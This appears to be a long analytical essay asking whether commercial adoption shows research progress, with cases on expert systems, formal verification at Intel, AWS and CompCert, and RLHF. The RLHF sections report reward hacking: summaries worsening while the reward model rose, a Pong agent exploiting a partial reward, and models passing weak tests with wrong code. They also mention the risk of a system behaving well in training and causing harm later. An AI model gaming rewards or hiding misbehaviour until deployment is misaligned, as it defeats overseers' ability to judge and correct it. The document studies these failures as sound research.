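Digital's years of using R1 are strong evidence that R1 configured computers well, but very weak evidence that rules could lead to general intelligence. Suppose there was a 90% chance that Digital would keep using R1 for years if it configured computers well, and a 5% chance if it did not. The likelihood ratio is then 18, which raises a probability of 50% to about 95%. For the claim about general intelligence, the ratio is close to 1, because Digital only wanted its orders configured and would have kept R1 whether or not the claim was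 true. The ratio may be slightly above 1, since a method that could not even configure a computer would have been a poor candidate for general intelligence.

Digital could see whether the diagrams were correct and roughly how much money it was saving. It had no reason to test R1 for common sense, for the ability to learn, or for the ability to carry its skills over to a new kind of task. (The commercial success of RLHF raises a similar question about alignment.)

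McDermott described R1's shortcomings openly, so his account shows how it did on all three. He had built it on the assumption that every customer had an endlessly long room, so it lined up the cabinets in a straight row and couldn't calculate the length of some cables. This caused no trouble in the factory, but when Digital planned to move the program into its sales offices, two of McDermott's colleagues spent about three months adding another 100 rules so that it could arrange equipment in a real room.

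R1 learned nothing from the thousands of orders it processed. People wrote every new rule, and McDermott remarked on how little anyone knew about building programs that could learn. Digital was paying a whole department to add the knowledge R1 could not learn itself, so the company did not need an experiment to discover this limitation. Its maintenance budget was the best evidence of this central problem, but few people outside the company would have thought to look there.

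R1 also depended on the fact that a configurer with enough knowledge can place the components in an order that never requires undoing a step. R1 could therefore identify the next step at each point and rarely had to search through alternatives. Many other problems, such as planning under uncertainty, don't have this property.

Even the choice of computer was lucky. McDermott's team nearly started with Digital's older PDP-11 line, which had more than ten times as many components and vaguer rules for combining them. McDermott thought that Digital would probably never have adopted R1 if they had. The success that other companies heard about was on a task that he called "a perfect size".

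Many specialists were warier than the market. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, noted that these programs focused narrowly on one task and often did not indicate the limits of their knowledge. At a 1984 panel that McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues (1985) published as *The Dark Ages of AI*, Drew McDermott of Yale (not the McDermott who wrote R1, who was also on the panel) said that experienced researchers were deeply worried that expectations were too high. Polit, at Digital itself, warned other companies not to expect too much.

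Alvin Weinberg expected specialists to overrate their own field, but many outsiders were more optimistic about expert systems than the specialists were. Although customers knew whether their own programs worked, specialists were better able to judge how widely the method would apply.

### What survived

Defenders of expert systems argue that the collapse makes the systems look worse than they were, because their methods survived inside ordinary software. This argument has considerable merit. Gill found that many companies were still enthusiastic and building important systems in the 1990s. In 1990, Cutter Information Corp. predicted that the term "expert systems" would soon disappear but that companies would use the technology more.

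Some expert-systems research can easily be traced to software still in use. Charles Forgy, the main designer of the language McDermott used to write R1, also devised the Rete algorithm, which saves a program from rechecking every rule each time a fact changes. Banks and insurers still use software descended from it to apply their rules on loans and claims. Few of the people who work with these products would call them artificial intelligence. A count of uptake would miss the benefit they get from this research, as it would miss inventors who use a scientific phrase without citing the paper it came from.

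This defence strengthens the first claim, because rules are still a good way to do work that people can spell out in advance, especially when a company must be able to explain its decisions. It doesn't help the second, because today's most capable AI systems are language models, which get most of their abilities from training on very large amounts of data rather than from handwritten rules.

Expert systems taught researchers something about general intelligence. R1 needed hundreds of rules for exceptions in one small part of one company's business, which suggested how much knowledge an ordinary person must have and how hard it would be to write it all down. Researchers learned this from the builders' records of what went wrong, and they would not have learned it from a growing list of satisfied customers.

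The bust also hurt the field. In *Implications for AI Research*, Senator compares the expert systems boom with the present one in language models. He observes that commercial potential drives AI booms, but the busts that follow affect research funding as well as investment. Researchers who accept commercial uptake as proof of their progress may find it hard to defend their work when customers leave, even if they leave for reasons that have little to do with the research.

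## Formal verification of chips and software

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a design meets a written specification, usually with a computer checking the proof. Companies that adopted it were using what its researchers had set out to build, whereas expert systems were a by-product of AI research. Independent researchers later tested one verified product intensively and found no errors in the parts its developers had proved correct.

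### Checking every state and proving a program

In *Intel's Successes with Formal Methods*, Harrison (2003) distinguished between what people actually want, the written specification, the engineers' model of the design, and the finished system. A proof connects only the specification and the model. If the specification leaves out something people wanted, or the chip differs from the model, the product can fail even though the proof is valid.

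One way to verify a design is model checking, in which a program explores every state the design can reach. Suppose two shop tills share a count of items sold, which starts at 0. To record a sale, a till reads the count and then writes back that number plus one. If each till records one sale, there are four steps, which can happen in six orders. In two of them, one till finishes before the other starts, and the count ends at 2. In the other four, both tills read 0 and both write 1, so the count misses a sale. A tester could run the tills for weeks without seeing this, because sales rarely overlap, but a model checker tries all six orders. The checker can only handle a limited number of states, so engineers usually give it a simplified design with only a few machines.

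A proof can cover infinitely many cases. Take a program that adds the numbers from 1 to n, one at a time. The claim is that after k steps the total is k(k + 1)/2. This is true at the start, when both are 0. If it is true after k steps, the next step adds k + 1, and

k(k + 1)/2 + (k + 1) = (k + 1)(k + 2)/2

which is the claim for k + 1 steps. The program is therefore correct for every n. Proof assistants such as Lean and Coq are programs that check each step of such an argument.

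But this proof assumes that numbers can be arbitrarily large. Many programs store whole numbers in 32 bits, with a maximum of 2,147,483,647. Such a program would fail at n = 65,536, where the total should be 2,147,516,416. The argument is still valid, but the model omits the machine's limit on the size of numbers.

### The Pentium and what followed

Intel released the Pentium processor in 1993 with a new, faster method of division. At each step, the chip looked up the next digit of the answer in a table of 2,048 entries. Five entries contained 0 instead of 2. Ken Shirriff examined the circuit under a microscope for *Intel's $475 million error* (2024) and found that a mathematical mistake had left out 16 entries, 11 of which did no harm.

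The fault affected about one division in 9 billion, so a billion random tests would have had about a one in ten chance of finding it. Intel's own testers found it in May 1994, and the company quietly corrected the design. In October a number theorist, Thomas Nicely, noticed that his computer was getting 1/824,633,702,441 wrong. Intel at first replaced chips only for customers who could convince it that they needed the accuracy. IBM stopped shipping Pentium computers on 12 December, and a week later Intel agreed to replace every faulty chip. Intel recorded a charge of $475 million in its 1994 annual report.

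More testing could not rule out another such fault. Harrison noted that an adder can receive 2¹⁶⁰ different pairs of numbers. A computer that tried a billion pairs a second would need about 5 × 10³¹ years to try them all.

Two Intel engineers, Bar Kama and Kaivola (2021), write that arithmetic has been a focus of formal verification at the company since the bug. Intel mainly uses symbolic simulation, which runs a model of the circuit on variables instead of particular 0s and 1s. If the inputs to an AND gate are a and b, the simulator records the output as "a and b", so a single run covers all four combinations. Engineers then check the resulting formulas against the specification. In the Pentium 4, this work exposed about 20 faults that Intel's engineers thought they would otherwise have missed, including one in multiplication that random inputs would trigger about once in 5 × 10²⁰ tries.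 AMD, a rival chip maker, used a theorem prover to check its chips' arithmetic.

Intel replaced much of its testing of the Core i7 processor with proof. *Replacing Testing with Formal Verification in Intel Core i7 Processor Execution Engine* (Kaivola, Ghughal and colleagues, 2009) describes the work on the part of the chip that carries out more than 2,700 kinds of elementary instruction. The team dropped the usual main stage of testing, in which engineers list interesting situations and generate random inputs until they have covered most of them. The proofs took about 20 person-years, and the team was about the same size as an ordinary testing team or slightly larger.

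Three faults got through to the first manufactured chips, fewer than in any other major part of the processor, and Intel had to fix them before production. Tests of the whole chip had caught two more. Formal verification missed three of these five faults because the specifications were wrong and two because the team hadn't finished the proofs in time.

This wasn't a controlled comparison. The team had years of experience with arithmetic circuits, which suit the method, and it was reporting on its own work. But once Intel had real chips to test, it could see what the proofs had missed. By the time *Hardware Security Leak Detection by Symbolic Simulation* was published in 2021, formal verification of these circuits had been standard in virtually all Core processor projects for two decades.

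### Amazon's lost data

Amazon Web Services (AWS), which rents out storage and computing power, has used formal methods since 2011 to look for mistakes in the design of its software. Its engineers began with TLA+, a language created by the computer scientist Leslie Lamport for writing precise descriptions of systems. They described the results in a 2015 paper, *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods*.

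An early success was with DynamoDB, a database that keeps copies of customers' data in several data centres. The engineer who designed the copying mechanism had found several early mistakes by simulating lost and reordered messages, running long stress tests and writing informal proofs. He then spent a couple of weeks learning TLA+ and writing a specification in it. A model checker, running on ten machines, found that a sequence of failures and recoveries could lose data. The shortest such sequence had 35 steps, and nobody had noticed the problem in design reviews, code reviews or tests.

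Another engineer wrote a specification of an algorithm with a known bug that had taken months of testing to find. The model checker found it in seconds. It then showed that the fix his team had already designed and reviewed did not work.

By 2015, seven teams at AWS were using TLA+, and engineers had applied it to ten large systems. Schwiderski-Grosche (2023), a manager at AWS, put the total at dozens of projects. The people reporting these successes had promoted the method inside the company. But a list of 35 steps that ends in lost data is much better evidence than a testimonial, because a sceptical colleague can follow the steps. Two engineers also wrote quite different specifications of the same algorithm, and both found the same bug.

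Formal methods had a bad reputation at Amazon before anyone there tried them. The engineer who introduced them had assumed they worked only on tiny problems. He changed his mind when he learned that a researcher had used a formal-methods tool to find serious bugs in Chord, a well-regarded system from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. To win over other engineers, he and his colleagues called their presentation "Debugging Designs" and at first avoided the words "formal", "verification" and "proof".

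Engineers who heard about TLA+ usually asked how they could know that the finished program matched the verified design. In 2015 the answer was "we do not know". *Systems Correctness Practices at AWS*, a 2025 update by Brooker and Desai, reports that AWS has partly closed this gap with a tool, built in 2023, that compares records of what a running system did with what its specification allows. The tool can only catch departures from the specification that occur, so it gives less assurance than a proof.

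Brooker and Desai also reported that many engineers had struggled with TLA+, which looks more like mathematics than programming. Since 2019, AWS has developed a language called P, in which designs look more like the communicating services AWS programmers already build. For critical security boundaries, such as the software that decides who may access what, AWS has gone beyond model checking and proved properties of the code itself.

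Amazon had a commercial reason to adopt these methods besides avoiding faults. Engineers are more willing to try a risky optimization when they can check that it is correct. In one case, they proved the correctness of changes that increased an encryption program's throughput by up to 94%.

### An attempt to break a verified compiler

A compiler translates the code that programmers write into instructions for a processor. A bug in the compiler can make a correct program run incorrectly. CompCert is a compiler for a large part of the C programming language, and its developers proved that most of its translation steps preserve the meaning of the program.

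In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues at the University of Utah tested CompCert and ten ordinary compilers, five of them commercial. They had written a tool, Csmith, to find compiler bugs, so a failure in CompCert would have been a good result for them.

Csmith generates random C programs, each of which ends by printing a number calculated from its variables. The researchers translated each program with several compilers and ran the results. If one version printed a different number from the rest, its compiler was almost certainly at fault. This method required every program to have exactly one correct answer, which was hard to guarantee because the C standard leaves 191 kinds of behaviour undefined and lets compilers choose between several options for another 52.

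In three years, the team reported more than 325 bugs, including 79 in GCC and 202 in LLVM, two widely used open-source compilers. Every ordinary compiler the team tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others, and the commercial ones did both within a few hours of testing. One version of GCC mistranslated a comparison so that 1 was treated as greater than 255. GCC's developers classed 25 of the bugs as serious enough to delay a release. Other programmers independently ran into at least eight of the mistranslation bugs in their own work, so these bugs did not only affect randomly generated code.

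CompCert mistranslated some programs too. Six of these bugs were in its unverified front end, which reads the source code. Two others arose because the specification of one processor did not mention that an instruction had room for only a 16-bit number. CompCert therefore produced numbers that were too large, which the next program in the chain rejected. The team also found a handful of crashes. CompCert's main developer responded partly by extending the proof to more of the front end.

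The team found no mistranslations in CompCert's middle section, the part of a compiler that rearranges a program to make it faster. The same section accounted for 49 of the 79 bugs in GCC and at least 75 of the 202 in LLVM. By early 2011, after about six years of processor time, Csmith could not find any mistranslations in the latest development version of CompCert. By comparison, the team's test of a million programs on 21 versions of GCC and LLVM, at five settings each, took roughly 2.3 years of processor time.

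Suppose a compiler with sound proofs had a 90% chance of passing this test and one without them had a 10% chance. The 10% is generous, since all ten ordinary compilers failed. The likelihood ratio would be 9, enough to raise the probability that the proofs were sound from 50% to 90%.

Random testing cannot show that no bugs remain, and Csmith did not generate programs with decimal fractions, text strings, recursion or some other common features of C. The proof did not cover the libraries and other software that a translated program needs. Yang and colleagues concluded that verification complements testing but does not replace it.

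Most programmers kept using ordinary compilers. CompCert lacked some useful features of C, and few compiler developers had the skills to extend its proofs. Judging compilers by popularity would have meant overlooking CompCert, even though it was eventually the only one of the eleven compilers tested with Csmith in which the tool could find no wrong-code errors.

### Who pays for a fault

Companies mostly adopted formal verification where they would have to pay for a visible failure. Intel could not repair a faulty circuit in a customer's computer with a software update, and after 1994 it knew how much a recall cost. Amazon's engineers worried most about bugs that permanently damaged customers' data, which no later fix could restore. Makers of ordinary software can usually release a fix, and their customers bear much of the cost until then.

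Harrison added that hardware is more modular than most software, and its proofs are easier to automate. The cost of a fault therefore does not explain the whole pattern.

Even companies with a lot to lose may see little benefit from formal verification. Kaivola and colleagues explained that engineers who test a chip diligently find most of the bugs and get most of the credit. Adding a little formal verification finds nothing new, and a thorough effort finds only a few obscure faults. Intel's projects had therefore usually kept it for areas where a missed fault would be "so visible and costly" that the extra work was justified.

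Formal verification has stayed rare elsewhere, including in the AI systems that companies deploy. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, says it is rare in production software because verified code is expensive to write.

Adoption by Intel or Amazon is thus better evidence than adoption by doctors who could not see that compression stockings failed. If Intel's proofs had been unsound, faults would have turned up in its chips, and the company could have noticed them and would have had a strong reason to stop using formal verification.

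### Was the field standing still?

For decades, few programmers outside these industries used formal verification, which might suggest that the field had stagnated. Some of its own practitioners were impatient. In *Formally verifying zlib*, Cuoq (2012) conceded that formal verification was "not yet the big deal that it could be". He was responding to John Regehr, who had helped test CompCert and had wondered when verification would finally matter. Regehr said he would happily use a proved-correct version of gzip, a file-compression program, if it was reasonably fast.

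The field made a lot of progress that the low uptake didn't reflect. Intel's first big effort to verify floating-point arithmetic, on the Pentium Pro, was a one-off research project. Product teams did the work for the Pentium 4, and by the Core i7 they could reuse enough methods and code to drop much of their testing. Researchers also built faster automatic solvers, which search for values that would make a formula true or false. The tools that AWS uses to prove properties of code rely on these solvers.

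But the critics were right that verification takes a lot of work. *Theorem-Proving Agent over Abstract Syntax Tree* (2026) gives the example of seL4, the core of an operating system, where verifying about 10,000 lines of C involved about 70,000 proof goals. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (2026) says verified software is rare because proofs have to be written by hand.

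AI is now removing much of that labour. The AI agent Aleph has proved 94% of the goals in VeriSoftBench, a benchmark drawn from real verification projects. But *Can Open-Weight LLMs Produce Kernel-Verified Coq Proofs?* (2026) gave six models with openly available weights one attempt at each of 100 Coq theorems, and the best proved 12 while three proved none. In *SeVerus* (2026), three newer agents succeeded less often, and at greater cost, when they had to prove more of the supporting results themselves.

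Companies are already using the newer tools. Microsoft is verifying its main encryption library as its engineers rewrite it. One of the engineers said "We are verifying code faster than we can write it" in a presentation from Lean (2026).

Regehr also more or less got his wish when programmers, making heavy use of Claude, produced a verified version of zlib, a library that uses the same compression method as gzip. Gopinathan (2026), in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, tested it with random inputs, much as Regehr and his colleagues had tested CompCert. In 105 million runs, he found no memory errors in the library's own code, but he found two bugs outside the part that the proofs covered, one of them in the software that every Lean program needs in order to run.

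Proof checkers can have bugs too. Trail of Bits' *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes one that made Lean accept a very short, invalid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, whose real proof is very long. Lean's developers have since fixed the bug.

Few practitioners adopted formal verification early on, mostly because proofs took so much work, so the low uptake was weak evidence about whether proofs were effective. Making proofs easier will not solve the problem of deciding what to prove. Experts wrote Intel's specifications, yet mistakes in them caused three of the five faults that the Core i7 team missed. For much software, nobody has ever written a precise specification, as Yang and colleagues pointed out about ordinary compilers.

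## How RLHF went from alignment research to standard practice

Most people can say which of two answers they prefer, even though nobody can precisely specify what makes an answer helpful. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) turns these preferences into a score and trains an AI model to give answers that score higher. Alignment researchers developed the method between 2017 and 2022, and companies that build chatbots now routinely use it or a method derived from it.

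### A base for harder methods

Paul Christiano worked on alignment at OpenAI from 2017 until early 2021. He thought the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people rate its actions by their likely consequences and train it to take the actions they rated highly. He expected problems with this approach, because consequences are hard to judge and a capable system might behave well in training but later do harm too quickly for anyone to correct it. He was more interested in methods that might overcome these problems, such as amplification, in which AI assistants help people judge work they could not judge alone.

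All these methods needed AI systems that could learn from human judgement, which is slow and expensive. Christiano found that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to, and many alignment researchers, thought such learning was impractical and so had little interest in what might go wrong if it worked. He developed RLHF partly to change their minds.

In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and gradually changes its behaviour to earn more. It may need thousands of hours of practice, and paying someone to watch all of it would be too expensive. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues avoided this expense by asking people about less than 1% of what the program did. They used the answers to train a second model, the reward model, which predicted what people would prefer and supplied the rewards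 for everything else.

### How the training works

The first step is to collect comparisons. *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training* (Lambert, 2026) gives the example of explaining the moon landing to a six-year-old. One answer says that the Apollo program "culminated in a successful lunar landing", and the other says that people built a special rocket. A person picks the better answer, presumably the one about the rocket.

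The second step is to fit the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The gap between two scores determines how likely a person is to prefer the first answer:

P(chosen preferred to rejected) = σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

If the scores are equal, the prediction is 50%. If the chosen answer scores 1 point more, it is 1/(1 + 0.37), or about 73%. Chess ratings work in much the same way, with the difference between two players' ratings predicting who will win. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce the average of

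loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

over all the comparisons. With a gap of 1 in the right direction, the loss is about 0.31. If the person had picked the other answer, it would be about 1.31, so the reward model pays more for a confident mistake than for a correct guess.

In the third step, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. The language model does not simply maximize r, however. It maximizes

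R = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x)/π₀(y|x))

Here π(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x, π₀(y|x) is that probability before this step, and β sets the size of the penalty for drifting from that starting point. If β is 0.1 and an answer has become 20 times as likely as at the start, the penalty is 0.1 × log 20, or about 0.3 points.

The penalty exists because the reward model only imitates human judgement, which it learned from a limited set of answers. A language model that strays far from those answers may produce text that scores highly but that people would dislike.

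### Backflips and video games

The 2017 experiments used simulated robots and Atari games. Contractors watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and usually chose between them in three to five seconds. The program had no access to each task's built-in score, so the researchers could use that score to check what it had learned.

With 700 comparisons, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on all eight robot tasks. Seven Atari games were harder, even with 5,500 comparisons. In the driving game Enduro, the program did better than a standard method that used the real score, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars. In Q*bert it never got past the first level, perhaps because short clips of the game are confusing.

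The researchers also taught a simulated robot to do backflips, a task for which it is hard to write down a reward. This took 900 comparisons and less than an hour. They made those comparisons themselves, so the result is weak evidence of how well untrained raters would have done.

Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 human comparisons took about five hours and would cost $36 at the American minimum wage, not much more than the $25 they spent on computing. Other researchers had already used human ratings and preferences to train programs, but for much simpler tasks. The new result was that human feedback could be cheap enough to train the large neural networks then in use.

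One failure foreshadowed later problems. When the team collected all the comparisons at the start of training, a program playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and it repeated the same rally indefinitely. The reward model had captured only part of what people wanted, and the program maximized that part.

### Summaries

Christiano hoped to have a version for language models by mid-2018, but it took until 2019. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained OpenAI's GPT-2 to continue a passage in a chosen style. They used only 5,000 comparisons, and people preferred the trained model's text to the original model's 86% of the time.

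They had less success with summaries. After 60,000 comparisons, their models had not learned to summarize very well and mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Raters still preferred these summaries to ones that people had written, but not to the first three sentences of the article. The researchers had told raters to penalize inaccuracy but not copying, and some raters seem to have looked for copied sentences as a quick way to check accuracy.

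For *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues worked much more closely with their raters, answering questions in a chat room and giving regular feedback. The raters agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, about as often as the researchers agreed with one another. The team trained models to summarize Reddit posts and compared the results with summaries the posters had written themselves.

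People preferred summaries from an RLHF model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original writers' own summaries 61% of the time. For a model about ten times as large, trained only to imitate the writers' summaries, the figure was 43%. Part of the improvement came from writing longer summaries. After correcting for length, people still preferred the summaries of a larger RLHF model (6.7 billion parameters) about 65% of the time.

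Stiennon and colleagues also tested the effect of optimizing a model too strongly for the reward, by training a series of models with progressively weaker penalties for drifting. The summaries improved at first and then got worse, but the reward model predicted continued improvement, so anyone tracking only the reward would have seen steady progress. Eventually, the reward model's scores were inversely related to people's preferences.

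The cost had also risen far above $36. Training the larger model took the equivalent of about 320 days on one graphics processor, and collecting the comparisons took thousands of hours. The researchers said they were partly motivated by the prospect of AI systems making subtle, dangerous mistakes. Such mistakes would be harder to spot than a bad summary, which anyone can recognize by reading the original post.

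### What InstructGPT improved

OpenAI's GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model released in 2020, had learned to predict the next piece of text on web pages, so it often continued a question instead of answering it. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT, which could follow instructions on all kinds of subjects.

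OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT. They first wrote examples of good answers for the model to imitate, then ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to each prompt. Ranking was efficient because an ordering of nine answers gives 36 pairwise comparisons. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's customers.

Contractors preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those of the full GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large. Other results were mixed.

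| Test | InstructGPT compared with GPT-3 |
|---|---|
| Contractors' preference, both models at full size | InstructGPT preferred 85% of the time, or 71% if GPT-3 first saw examples of good answers |
| Invented facts in tasks such as summarizing | 21% of answers, down from 41% |
| Toxic text, when asked to be respectful | About 25% less |
| Toxic text, with no such request | About the same |
| Toxic text, when asked for it | Much more |
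| Social bias | No improvement |
| Some reading and translation tests | Worse, though mixing in some of GPT-3's original training reduced the loss |

RLHF accounted for only part of InstructGPT's improvement, since imitating the contractors' examples also helped. The fairest way to measure what RLHF added is to compare InstructGPT with a model that had only imitated those examples. Contractors preferred InstructGPT about 73% of the time.

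Most of the people who judged the models had also supplied the preferences used to train them, which could have biased the result. But contractors who had supplied no training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate. Customers had written the prompts for earlier versions of InstructGPT, which may also have favoured it, but prompts written for GPT-3 gave similar results.

InstructGPT still made odd mistakes. When someone asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating, it offered several theories. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that the training data contained too few questions with false premises, and that the model hedged too much because they had told contractors to reward humility. The model usually followed instructions even when doing so could cause harm.

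Using RLHF to turn GPT-3 into the largest InstructGPT model took less than 2% as much computing as training GPT-3 itself. Ouyang and colleagues paid attention to this because they thought developers might not adopt an alignment method that was expensive or made models worse at other tasks. A company could now get a model its customers liked better for far less than it would cost to train a bigger one, which was a good reason to adopt RLHF whatever it thought about alignment.

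### How it spread

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, after training it in much the same way as InstructGPT. ChatGPT made RLHF famous, though people disagree about how much RLHF contributed to its success. OpenAI was hardly an independent adopter, because its own researchers had developed the method and some of them had gone on to build it into products. Adoption by other companies is better evidence of progress, although many of them were copying a visible success.

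Some researchers hoped to do without RLHF, and in 2023 developers of open models, which anyone can download, often trained them only on examples of good answers. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) concludes that this was not enough for the best results, and that developers repeatedly found they needed RLHF or something similar. Lambert knows the practice well because he has built several open models with these methods, but he is also an enthusiast. Large companies built on RLHF by adding more training stages, and he cites Meta's Llama 3.1 and Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B as examples.

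Other developers made the method simpler. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a way to train on comparisons without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. It relies on the fact that the formula for R has an exact solution, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) sets out. The model that maximizes the average of R gives each answer the probability

π*(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

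where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log(π*(y|x)/π₀(y|x)) + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for any two answers to the same prompt, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from the other. Putting the rest into the reward model's loss gives

loss = −log σ(β log(π(chosen)/π₀(chosen)) − β log(π(rejected)/π₀(rejected)))

This formula contains only the language model's own probabilities, before and during training. Suppose β is 0.5, and training has tripled the probability of the chosen answer and cut the probability of the rejected answer to a third of its earlier value. The gap is then 0.5 × (log 3 + log 3), or about 1.1, which gives a predicted preference of 75% for the chosen answer.

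The original experiments found that this method worked as well as RLHF or better, with almost no tuning. Lambert is a little more cautious, and says it gets 80% or more of the final performance for much less money and effort. He says it dominated open models in 2024.

Developers also began to replace human raters with AI. In 2022 Anthropic, a company founded by former OpenAI staff, described a method called Constitutional AI, in which a model compares answers according to written principles. By 2026, according to Lambert, much of the feedback in RLHF came from AI. Some methods descended from RLHF use no reinforcement learning and others use little human feedback, so the number of companies that have adopted RLHF depends on how broadly the term is defined.

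Lambert's textbook came out in print in July 2026, and the publisher prepared a corrected reprint in October. RLHF is now only one part of post-training, which is everything developers do to a model after its initial training on vast amounts of text. Lambert is already thinking of presenting a second edition as a book about post-training.

### One stage of eight

The newer part is reinforcement learning on answers that a program can check. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, used a competition problem that asks how many pairs of whole numbers x and y between −100 and 100 satisfy

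12x² − xy − 6y² = 0

The answer is 117, so the program gives a reward of 1 for 117 and 0 for anything else. For code, the program can run tests. Nobody has to compare answers, and there is no learned reward model to exploit, although a model may still learn to pass a badly written test with incorrect code.

The rest of the process is much the same as in RLHF, and developers can often use the same software for both. *Relax* (Zhang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) introduces a training system from the Chinese company Xiaohongshu and lists seven earlier open-source systems, including OpenRLHF. It credits training on checkable answers with teaching models to reason step by step and verify their own work.

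In September 2026, researchers at Amazon published a complete recipe that shows how the two kinds of training fit together. Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Rufus-Air*, began with an open model that had only had its initial training, and put it through eight stages:

1. Imitating good answers
2. Reasoning
3. Coding
4. Following instructions
5. Using tools
6. Working as a coding agent
7. Searching the web
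8. RLHF

The model's developers put RLHF last because a model can easily exploit a learned reward, and they wanted to train on that reward as briefly as possible. The earlier stages had made the model's answers longer without making them much more useful, and none had explicitly checked the final answers for harmful content. RLHF was meant to make answers concise, helpful and harmless.

Chang and colleagues collected no new human judgements. They took 75,815 prompts from a public collection, had the model answer them, and scored the answers with a reward model that another group had released. They subtracted points from answers that were too long.

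On a test of difficult prompts, the model's win rate against an older GPT-4 model rose from 83% to 89%, and on creative writing it rose from 39% to 53%. An AI judge decided the winners. No person had to rate the model's answers in this stage or in the test, whereas in earlier work contractors watched clips of robots.

The team reported that the model got noticeably worse at coding and following instructions when they used the prompts without first removing faulty examples. A more varied set of prompts was too difficult for the reward model to score reliably, and the language model got worse at scientific reasoning. The reward model also could not evaluate whether an answer met a complicated set of requirements. RLHF worked best on fairly simple requests, and the team used other rewards for the harder ones.

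A single recipe cannot show what every company does. Leading companies keep many training details secret, and some may still pay for a lot of human feedback. But Lambert gave a similar account in March 2026, saying that developers still used human preferences although the industry's attention had moved elsewhere.

### Debate and amplification

In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems to argue against each other in front of a human judge. They hoped that a person who could not find the flaw in an answer on their own would recognize it once the opposing system pointed it out. They described debate and amplification as two ways to use human preferences to align systems stronger than people. They had tested debate only in a basic experiment with images of handwritten digits.

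In 2021, OpenAI researchers used RLHF to train models to summarize whole books. Raters cannot easily check such summaries. In 2022, Ouyang and colleagues still described RLHF as a building block for several proposals to align superhuman systems.

Debate remains an active research topic. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026), which the Australian government helped to fund, cites several recent papers on how to make it work. But neither debate nor amplification is among the eight stages of Amazon's recipe. Lambert's textbook has chapters on reward models, AI feedback and tool use, but none on either method. Judging by public accounts, companies adopted training on preferences and mostly left the more ambitious methods to researchers, though some may use those methods without saying so.

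AI feedback and amplification both use an AI system to do some of the judging. But developers often use AI feedback to replace human raters who could have done the job, while Christiano wanted AI assistants to help people judge work they couldn't judge on their own.

Companies probably had little commercial reason to go further at first. Their customers mostly wanted help with writing, questions and other everyday tasks, and raters could judge the answers reasonably well. When companies later wanted models to solve harder problems, they could make much progress with mathematics and programming problems that a computer could check.

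## Whether the adoption of RLHF marked progress in alignment

Whether the adoption of RLHF was progress in alignment depends partly on the part of alignment in question. RLHF clearly helps a model do what people want when they can judge the result. Making a model reliable when people can't judge the result is harder, and RLHF's popularity is poor evidence of progress on that.

### Christiano's defence

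In January 2023, about two months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Christiano answered critics who thought that RLHF research had done more harm than good. He argued that researchers can seldom make progress on a hard problem until someone has implemented the basic solution. It is difficult to interest people in a fault that RLHF would fail to fix when nobody has used RLHF or seen the fault, and existing models have plenty of cruder ones. He also argued that researchers learn more about how a system fails by building it than by arguing about it.

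He thought much earlier alignment research had suffered from this lack of experience. It dealt with problems that RLHF could solve, so it mattered only if human feedback was too expensive to use. Once he and his colleagues had shown that human feedback was affordable, others could study the ways RLHF actually fails.

RLHF reduced faults such as GPT-3's tendency to invent facts. It also gave researchers concrete failures to study, such as summaries that got worse while the reward model predicted they were improving.

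Debate and other harder methods took longer than Christiano had hoped. He had expected them to start giving interesting results on fairly small language models, but later judged that he had underestimated the necessary size by a factor of about 100. He thought the best argument against the value of his work was that alignment researchers could have waited for somebody else to develop RLHF and spent the time on methods that suited smaller models.

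Christiano also said that not every improvement to RLHF helps with alignment. He wanted researchers to "reject a vague association between 'RLHF progress' and 'alignment progress'" and to explain which important failure their work would address. One problem he gave as an example was training a model to answer correctly when people can't easily judge the answer and no other check exists.

### Habryka's objection

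Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, replied that RLHF had removed an obstacle to selling AI. He thought RLHF was almost the only substantial difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. Earlier chatbots had failed largely because their developers couldn't stop them from saying controversial things, which RLHF let developers do. ChatGPT then drew money into AI and set off a race between Google and Microsoft, two companies Habryka considered less careful than the laboratories already in the lead. He estimated that it brought in about $10 billion of extra investment.

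Christiano gave RLHF much less of the credit. ChatGPT was a conversational assistant that anyone could easily try, and most people had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He expected they would soon have noticed anyway, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. He also doubted that holding back RLHF would have made anyone safer, because people would have underestimated AI for longer and then faced more abrupt change.

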